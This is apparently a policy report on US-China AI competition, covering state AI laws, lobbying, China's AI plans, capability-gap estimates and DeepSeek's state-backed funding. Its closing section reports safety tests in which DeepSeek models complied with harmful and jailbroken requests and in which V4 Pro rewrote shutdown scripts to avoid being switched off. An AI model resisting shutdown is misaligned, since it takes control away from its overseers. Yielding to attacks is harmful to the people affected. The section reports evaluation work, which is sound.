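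*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would override state laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither California nor New York has that last power. If such a bill became law, developers would face a stricter federal rule in place of the state ones.

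As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or RAISE. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the mix of state laws to outlast the election but think a federal standard has become possible.

### Who spreads the account, and who pays them

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and three co-authors studied how the technology industry uses the idea of a race with China, and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, based its article largely on their paper. They found that companies cited the race when asking for very different things. Defence contractors used it to ask for military spending. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received one worth $249 million. Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that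 China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Some AI industry money now goes into elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political committee called Leading the Future in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million to back candidates favourable to the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two committees, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. It also funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

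The article discloses the researchers' own connections. One co-author, Shakeel Hashim, edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also supports the journalism centre that employs the article's author. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Besides funding criticism of the race story, it has funded two research organisations that helped spread it, RAND and CSET, which also helped shape Biden's policy of keeping advanced chips from China.

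Ó hÉigeartaigh's broadest claim, which Rendall and colleagues quote, is that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Statements, advertisements and donations are good evidence of who promotes the story, but they do not show how many legislators changed a vote because of it.

A company's interest in a claim does not make it false. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has said it is essential "to maintain a decisive lead in the AI race". AEI, a conservative think tank, reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, a security expert, agreed with him at a hearing. Neither man works for an AI developer. Anthropic is a harder case for both sides, because Amodei wants democracies to build powerful AI first, yet his company endorsed SB 53. People who believe in the race can still disagree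 about whether a particular law would make the United States lose it. That depends on how much the law costs, how much that would reduce the American lead, and what rules Chinese companies face.

### What the laws cost

Before SB 53 took effect, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated the cost of US safety laws, which its author supports. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models, had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, the essay assumed that a large company could do similar work for $25 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told the author that complexity, staff and delay would raise the figure about tenfold, to 1 per cent. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, a cost of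 1 to 2 per cent would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

This calculation is rough and holds only for very large companies. $25 million would be 2.5 per cent of a $1 billion training run, before any allowance for delay. The tenfold adjustment rests on a few conversations. Delay also matters most in a race, and a budget does not measure it well. Still, neither SB 53 nor RAISE makes a developer wait for permission to release a model, and the revenue threshold spares small companies most of the duties. Publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents seems unlikely to delay a large developer by more than a few weeks.

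Chip sales matter far more to the balance of computing power. The essay cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if chip smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. Those sales have mostly not happened, partly because Beijing has held them up, so the smaller US lead remains a risk.

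According to the essay, opponents of regulation who favour chip exports, such as Sacks, are inconsistent. That is not quite fair to Sacks, because both positions fit his aim of spreading American technology. But a 1 per cent rise in training costs matters even less for that aim, because customers choose a supplier for many reasons besides price.

Laws on the use of AI could do more harm to American competitiveness. Colorado's original act would have required employers and schools that used AI in important decisions to assess the effects every year and allow appeals. Most organisations with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the yearly assessments. Some organisations would probably have stopped using AI, and according to the essay, putting AI to use is where China is likely to compete hardest. SB 53, by contrast, might help American competitiveness. It requires developers to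 describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, which gives them a reason to improve their defences against thieves, including Chinese spies.

### China's own rules

The argument also rests on the false premise that Chinese developers are free of such burdens. Since 2022 companies in China have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Since August 2023 they have also had to pass a security assessment and register the model before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. Rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on much AI-made content and hidden labels in its files.

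Chinese regulators enforce registration seriously, at least for prominent chatbots. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators approved it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. That June it announced that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products. These figures come from the regulator itself and don't show how many offenders it missed. There is even less evidence on how well companies follow the labelling rules.

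Ernie Bot waited more than five months for approval, which is fairly good evidence that China's 2023 rules delayed a product, but there is no good evidence that they slowed the underlying technology. The rules exempt research and models that the public cannot use, so a laboratory can keep training while it waits for approval. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within four months while the rules were in force. It might have moved faster without them, but Chinese developers have also been short of advanced chips, and nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

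The comparison has limits, because Chinese assessments mostly cover political content, and a company can pass one without showing that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon. But having to get approval before launch burdens a company more than anything in SB 53 or RAISE. Chinese officials have faced the same trade-off as American ones. They softened the draft of the 2023 rules by adding the exemption for research and language about encouraging innovation to the final version.

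### Stopped, weakened or delayed

Opponents stopped SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but California enacted a different frontier AI law a year later. That law and New York's are much weaker than SB 1047. The claim about China was part of the campaign for weaker laws, but the surviving evidence points more to worries about start-ups and California's industry, the experts' preference for transparency, and New York's wish to match California. Most of these causes would have existed without a Chinese competitor.

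The race with China is much more central to the case for pre-emption in Washington, but the argument has so far failed in Congress. Nearly every senator who talked of beating China in 2025 still voted to let the states keep their laws. The race can also be an argument for more government control. CERRE (2026), a European research centre, observes that the Trump administration has increasingly asserted government influence over the AI industry in the name of beating China, which brings American policy closer to the Chinese model. The Senate's draft proposal to let the government block unsafe models would extend that influence further.

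## What China's government is competing for: the AI Plus plan

Whether the United States is racing China depends partly on what the Chinese government wants. The government has set out its aims at length, mainly in the 2017 national AI plan, the 2025 AI Plus initiative and the Five-Year Plan that began in 2026. It uses these documents to instruct officials and send signals to companies, so they are good evidence of its priorities, although a secret programme would not appear in them.

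### From first-mover advantage to AI in everything

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) comes closest to American talk of a race. China's cabinet called AI "a new focus of international competition", pointed to the strategies of developed countries and set out to build a "first-mover advantage". The cabinet wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) in 2030.

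The drafters wanted to move faster partly because other countries were moving, and they expected early leadership to bring advantages, as in a race. But they measured success by the size of the AI industry and the standing of its research, and they didn't identify any AI system that would end the competition once built. They relied on the state to plan research and training but let companies choose technologies and products. They wanted civilian and military researchers to share results, and they promised initial AI laws and the ability to assess security risks by 2025.

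Eight years later the emphasis had moved to using AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to have a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035. The devices include phones, cars and household appliances, so China could come near the penetration target by replacing old phones, without changing much in its factories or hospitals.

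The state and private companies share the cost. The State Council promised long-term state capital, government purchasing and arrangements for sharing investors' risk, and a national AI fund now invests in companies. The council also wants to link computing centres into a national network and support open-source AI, and it encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a companion policy translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises".

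On safety, the council called for better laws, security assessments and protection against the risks of opaque models, but it set no numerical targets comparable to its 70 and 90 per cent targets for adoption. Fisman and Wang's study of workplace deaths suggests that numerical safety targets can make a difference. A local official judged only on adoption would have a reason to hurry regardless of what the United States was doing.

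In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which extends AI Plus and adds half a sentence on general AI. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners promise to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The translator added "actively", which is not in the Chinese sentence reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

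Readers disagree about how new this is. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium's analysts think the cautious verb means Beijing is not yet convinced that building ever larger models is the only route. A commenter on the forum post replied that the same Chinese term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and is closer to "general-purpose AI", which could describe today's chatbots. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, had also urged attention to developing general AI.

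The planners showed more urgency about chips. They promised "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and other weak points in China's supply chains, but did not list AI models among them. They promised only feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that a push towards AGI would need, although AI Plus had called for faster progress on the technology. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued", while Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, saw an "all-in embrace" as the plan took shape. The two descriptions fit different parts of the policy, because Beijing is betting heavily on AI in robots and industry and much less on any one route to general AI.

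### Whether Beijing and Silicon Valley want the same thing

Several researchers conclude from such plans that the United States and China are not in a single race. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, said in its *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that people in China are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to transform the economy and want it in factories, clinics and government offices. He says American laboratories concentrate on AGI.

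In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan writes that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption, and AI in physical products such as cars and robots. Efficiency means getting more out of fewer chips. Alibaba, for example, stores the numbers in its Qwen models less precisely, which can halve the memory they need without hurting performance. Chan attributes this approach partly to Beijing's policies and partly to necessity, because Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips than American ones.

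Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. The lack of such a move is better evidence of Beijing's aims than the wording of a plan, because a government can leave an ambition out of a document more easily than it can hide the chips and power stations needed to pursue it.

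Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the rivalry is intense but has no single finish line. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he separates competition over the best models, computing infrastructure, whose technology the world uses, and AI in machines and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in another. He therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies ahead in advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in cheap, widely used technology and in factories. An earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted at least five races.

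In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI" and that the race to AGI is between American companies. They found that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "dangerous fiction", which Transformer quotes, refers to the narrower story that the two countries are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. He considers that story dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling.

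Much of this argument compares Chinese officials with American companies. The two governments' aims look more alike. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks wants the world to run on American technology. Beijing also wants foreign developers to build on its models, and both governments want their industries to adopt AI quickly. Their shared goal is economic, and in an economic competition a country that adopts AI a year late can still catch up.

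The difference between the companies is also smaller. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and the leadership of Zhipu AI all talk about AGI, but they have much less money for it than US companies. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Low spending can reflect a lack of funds and chips as much as a lack of ambition.

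Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argue that real AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. On this view, a robotics programme is also AGI research. The Five-Year Plan also includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its goals for brain science. Chan's distinction between physical integration and the pursuit of AGI is therefore less sharp than it looks.

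In 2026, Beijing held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to reduce its dependence on American technology. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would be very unlikely to do this. In chips, however, each government's actions do seem to push the other to do more. Chan thinks American export controls are slowing Chinese laboratories now but also giving Beijing a stronger reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off.

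Military AI is a stronger objection to the view that China wants AI mainly for its economy. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises the Chinese armed forces' move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which uses AI, unmanned systems and networked information. These systems don't require AGI, so the US and Chinese armed forces could be in an arms race over drones and targeting software even if neither government is trying to build a superintelligence.

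Beijing's aims could also change quickly. Trivium China notes that AI agents became popular only a few months before the Five-Year Plan, yet the planners included them. If an American laboratory showed that AGI was close and would give its owner great power, Beijing could presumably revise its priorities just as quickly. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared alongside Chan, thinks racing is already more "baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States. He sees the American talk of a race more as a justification for policies chosen for other reasons. Neither he nor Chan thinks the competition is only a race.

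American talk of a race may also weaken AI safety in China, though the evidence here is only one anecdote. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening claim of a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

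### How many months behind

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into one index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

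Converting test scores into a gap in months involves some guesswork, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose a Chinese model released in September scores 75, and American models scored 72 in January and 78 in May. Counting from the January model gives a gap of eight months, which is too long because the Chinese model scored higher than that model. Counting from the May model gives four months, which is too short. A line drawn through the American scores reaches 75 in March, so the gap is six months. The blogger scaling01 prefers this last method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

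The choice of tests matters as much. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so public tests probably understate how far behind they are too. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that open models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026.

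News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller:

- Caixin (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a difference of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models.
- Bloomberg Intelligence, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), found 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year.
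- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

These numbers come from different comparisons, so they do not form a trend. A small percentage gap can also correspond to a long delay. If the best American model improves from 90 to 93 points on a test over seven months, a Chinese model that then scores 90 is about 3 per cent behind and also seven months behind. Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, whether or not the gap in underlying ability has narrowed.

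The delay also varies by skill. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a July report by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on cyberattack tests. Cyberattack performance matters more in a military comparison than a high score on general questions. None of these estimates include models that companies keep for internal use, where the gap could be wider or narrower.

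The gap may soon grow. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of their success, since they also publish real innovations. To the extent that their success depends on distillation, Chinese companies can follow American ones closely but would find it harder to overtake them, because they would have no better models to copy.

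### Compute, money, robots and use

The gap between the United States and China is much wider on other measures than on model quality, and neither country leads on all of them. The table takes its count of notable models from Stanford, as reported by Caixin, its compute shares from Foreign Affairs, and its robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics. The Chinese spending figure is a forecast Bank of America made in mid-2025.

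| Measure | United States | China | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models since 2023 | Ahead throughout | Seven months behind on average | Close |
| Notable models, AI Index 2026 | 50 | 30 | Fairly close |
| Share of the world's AI compute | About 70% | About 10% | United States far ahead |
| AI investment planned or forecast for 2025 | Up to $320 billion by four companies alone | $84 billion to $98 billion in all | United States far ahead |
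| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 394,000 | 2.03 million | China far ahead |

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but its models are only some months ahead. Chinese developers' efficiency, their use of distillation and the spread of published research partly explain the small gap. More chips also let a company serve more customers and run more experiments, so the American advantage could widen if AI takes over more of the work of AI research.

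The two countries also fund AI differently. Bank of America expected the Chinese government to supply up to $56 billion of the 2025 total, more than half. In the United States, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI, according to Stanford's 2026 index, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026. The Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024. China's government probably spends more on AI than America's does, but American companies spend far more than the Chinese state and Chinese companies combined.

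China's clearest lead is in robots, but most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement and contain little AI. China also has several times as many factory workers, so the difference in robots per worker is much smaller than the difference in total robots. The number of robots is better evidence of China's capacity to make and install machines than of a present lead in AI. That capacity would help if AI made robots more flexible.

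Adoption is Beijing's main goal, but it is also the one on which it is hardest to say who is ahead, because there is no equally simple number for it. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and that developers now build more new versions from Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Edelman says American companies have told him privately that they use Chinese models despite misgivings, because these cost about 5 per cent as much. But downloads bring in no revenue by themselves, and many developers try a model they never put to work. Neither downloads nor smartphone sales show how much a factory or hospital gains from AI.

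China's position could improve if electricity became scarcer than chips. Edelman notes that China has more spare grid capacity and is adding more, while new American power plants face long waits to connect. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power and revives its manufacturing. China also has many companies that could benefit. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Measures aimed at one or two Chinese companies would leave the others in place, and competition among those companies gives them a reason to hurry.

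### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

The United States has overestimated a rival and raced against it before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies warned that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade the agencies that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States. Kennedy's government still ordered a large expansion, which eventually reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force and overtook the American total around 1970. It might have done so anyway, but the American expansion gave it another reason to build more missiles.

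Some claims about Chinese AI are similarly doubtful. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, which is far from true if private spending is included. Commissions and think tanks have urged the US government to start a Manhattan Project for AGI, although Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese one.

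The comparison fails in an important respect. Moscow could hide how few missiles it had, but anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, and those tests confirm that China is a strong competitor. American leaders also mostly say that the United States is ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China in 2026 as second and "trailing substantially". The more likely mistake today is to misjudge China's intentions, which photographs cannot establish. Even a correct judgement could go out of date faster than it did with missiles, since a computing cluster that trains models for factories one month can train something else the next. The nearest equivalent to the 1961 photographs would be a reliable count of the advanced chips in China's largest data centres, together with evidence of whether the state was gathering them into one project.

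## DeepSeek: a private Chinese lab that took state investment

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company whose R1 model matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within four months. It built R1 without selling a share to the state or any other outsider. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the research from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded. The company took no outside venture capital until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). It then raised about 156.5 billion yuan (roughly $23 billion) in two rounds between June and October, and state-backed investors supplied almost a fifth of the money. Its record therefore covers the periods before and after the state became a shareholder.

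### Two rounds in five months

The June round raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang led it with about 20 billion yuan of his own money (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*), although some reports had expected the "Big Fund", the state's semiconductor investment fund, to lead. The internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which Beijing had set up the year before, contributed about 980 million yuan (Guo, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*), which was 2 per cent of the round.

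DeepSeek started a second funding round in July with a target of 50 billion yuan and finished in October with 105.5 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the company was worth about 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) after the round, which it calls the largest venture financing by a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), on the financial site Eastmoney, relays details first reported in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. People close to the deal said DeepSeek doubled the target because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and the company worried that an AI bubble might burst.

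State-backed investors supplied about 27 per cent of the second round. The table gives estimates of each one's contribution, based on its share in company records and the 10 billion yuan that Tencent reportedly invested. The figure for the national AI fund comes from The Information.

| State-linked investor | Business | Approximate investment (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Telecoms | 8.0 billion |
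| Citic Securities | Brokerage | 8.0 billion |
| Fund linked to China Life | Insurance | 5.0 billion |
| China Telecom | Telecoms | 3.0 billion |
| Two CICC vehicles | Investment banking | 2.0 billion |
| Fund linked to SMIC | Chipmaking | 1.7 billion |
| National AI fund | State investment in AI | 1.0 billion |

Most of this money came from state-controlled companies with businesses of their own, and the central government's dedicated AI fund was the smallest contributor on the list. China Mobile and China Telecom both sell cloud computing, so they had a commercial reason to invest in the developer of a popular model.

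### What the state's money bought

State investment gave the government very little control over DeepSeek. In June every outside investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into a holding entity run by Liang, give up its votes and promise to keep its shares for five years, or until DeepSeek listed on a stock exchange if that came sooner. The fund bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, but Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026) reports that the fund held about 0.28 per cent in July, which is too little to decide a vote.

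Guo reports that the October investors also have no votes. They own their shares through a second holding entity, which has 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Liang owns 99 per cent of the company that manages both entities, according to Liu's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026). The national AI fund does not appear among the second entity's partners, so it probably bought shares directly again. In total, state-backed investors seem to own about 5 per cent of DeepSeek.

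DeepSeek could dictate terms because investors wanted more shares than it had to sell. In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), Yang reports that the company vetted investors, gave them little information and refused almost every request for better conditions. Some state investors stayed out because their own rules barred them from investing through such a structure. No account of either round mentions a condition about safety, chips or open-weight release, though the contracts are not public and may contain unreported conditions.

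Liang also told investors in May that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, and that he remained committed to AGI. In its AI Plus plan, the State Council mainly calls for using AI in factories, clinics and government offices. State-backed companies therefore invested in a laboratory whose stated goal is closer to OpenAI's than to Beijing's, although a more capable model would serve both goals.

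A stock market listing could change DeepSeek's incentives more than the state's stake has. Liu cites reports that DeepSeek hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai and plans to start trading there in 2027. A listing would release investors from the five-year lock-up, bring in shareholders who expect profits, and require DeepSeek to disclose more about its business.

### The national AI fund and the Big Fund

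The National AI Industry Investment Fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The money came from the third phase of the Big Fund, officially the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund. The central government set up the Big Fund in 2014 to reduce China's dependence on foreign chips. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 344 billion in its third, which began in 2024.

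The Big Fund has a mixed record. It helped finance SMIC, now China's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory-chip maker YMTC. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating the fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several managers at the firm that ran its investments. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group whose subsidiaries the fund had backed, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court-led restructuring. In 2025 a court gave the group's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

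These cases show how state money can go missing, but showing that the Big Fund did more harm than good would require an estimate of what Chinese chipmakers would have achieved without it. Many local guidance funds never raised the money they announced. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) counted 1,741 such funds in early 2020, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan against a combined target of 11 trillion.

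DeepSeek was a safer investment than an unproven chip factory because its models were already among the most widely used in the world. Liang had also invested 20 billion yuan of his own money, which gives him a strong reason not to waste the rest of the funding.

### The state as manager of an ecosystem

In an essay for The Wire China written before the June round closed, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers an explanation for why Beijing would want so small a stake. She argues that the Chinese government manages innovation much as a technology company manages an online platform, an approach she calls "platform state capitalism". The government attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and restricts what they can take out of the country. In her view, it would be naive to see the investment as simple support for a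 national champion.

Zhang compares the investment to Alibaba's funding of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. Alibaba provided some of that funding as credits for its cloud service, so the start-ups became its customers. In Zhang's account, the state hopes for something similar from DeepSeek. If DeepSeek designs its models to run well on Chinese chips, people who use the models will want those chips, and developers will write software for them.

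The national AI fund's investments fit this account. It spent about 2 billion yuan, or 3 per cent of its starting capital, on DeepSeek over the two rounds, and Zhang describes it as investing across the whole industry, from chip design to applications. The other investors also look like an ecosystem, since they include makers of chips, phones, cars and household appliances. But DeepSeek asked for investors that could become industrial partners, so the list may reflect Liang's plans as much as the government's.

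DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips is weak evidence that state investment influenced the company. DeepSeek worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Ascend chips, the best Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. It released the first V4 models in April 2026, two months before it had a state shareholder, so the state's stake cannot have caused the move unless DeepSeek expected the investment and was trying to please the state.

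Beijing had other ways to influence the company. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. Government pressure seems to have delayed DeepSeek. The company's concern about Nvidia prices in 2026 suggests that it still wants American chips and may spend some of the state's money on them.

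Export controls are a better test, because the government proposed them after Zhang wrote. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* explains that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

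This is roughly what Zhang's account predicts, since the government would keep valuable technology at home while foreign developers continued to build with Chinese models. It was a fairly safe prediction, because China had already restricted exports of recommendation algorithms in 2020. The ministry also listed preventing misuse among its aims, and a government worried mainly about security might have drafted similar rules. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its strongest models, the controls might apply to them, and the state would then have more power over the company than its shares give it.

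Zhang warns that a government with a stake in an AI laboratory may hesitate to act against it on safety. She is writing about the United States, but the same conflict of interest exists in China. A 5 per cent stake adds little to it, because Chinese officials already had a strategic reason to want DeepSeek to succeed.

### Whether guidance funds pick or produce better firms

Zhang concludes that nobody should dismiss Chinese state investment as waste. Whether that is right depends partly on whether state funds improve AI firms or only pick firms that would have grown anyway. Public money would speed up the technology only if it improves the firms.

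Beraja and colleagues found that government guidance funds backed AI firms with fewer software products, and that these firms then grew faster. This suggests that the funds did not simply pick the firms that already looked strongest. But a firm with two products can double its output more easily than a firm with 20, and officials may steer contracts towards companies their own funds have backed. Either could explain the faster growth, and the study cannot rule them out because governments did not hand out the money at random.

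An earlier study by three of the same economists, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), came closer to isolating a cause. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared Chinese facial-recognition companies before and after they won police contracts, some from places with a lot of surveillance video and others from places with little. Companies with access to more video went on to develop substantially more commercial software. The difference came from data rather than capital. Language models learn mostly from text and code that is already public, so DeepSeek would gain less from this kind of help.

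The best private firms may also avoid state money. For *Investing with the Government* (2024), Colonnelli, Li and Liu showed Chinese investment firms profiles of possible investors, with features such as government ties assigned at random. The firms had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would match them with real partners. On average, the firms disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they feared political interference, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. A guidance fund may therefore end up with weaker firms because stronger ones turn it down.

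DeepSeek avoided this problem by accepting state money without giving the state voting rights. In Beraja and colleagues' data, the government fund tends to invest before private investors do, but DeepSeek received state money after R1 had made it famous, and in June that money came alongside far larger private sums. The state neither discovered DeepSeek nor paid for the models that made its name. The new money may speed up later models, but it is too recent to tell.

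### DeepSeek's safety record before and after

DeepSeek's early models had weak safeguards. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 harmful requests from a standard test, and it complied with all of them. An early version of OpenAI's o1 complied with 26 per cent. That September, when CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, an updated R1 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison.

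The newest evidence comes from a test that DeepSeek paid for. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, compares the August 2026 version of V4 Pro with the April version and with models from Moonshot, Zhipu and OpenAI. Concordia AI found that safety had improved substantially since April. It says it agreed its fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

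The August model still had serious weaknesses. When Concordia ran it without guardrails, the extra filters a company can place around a model, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. Guardrails reduced this to 12 per cent. When attackers kept adapting their attempts to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points. The results without guardrails matter because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without DeepSeek's guardrails.

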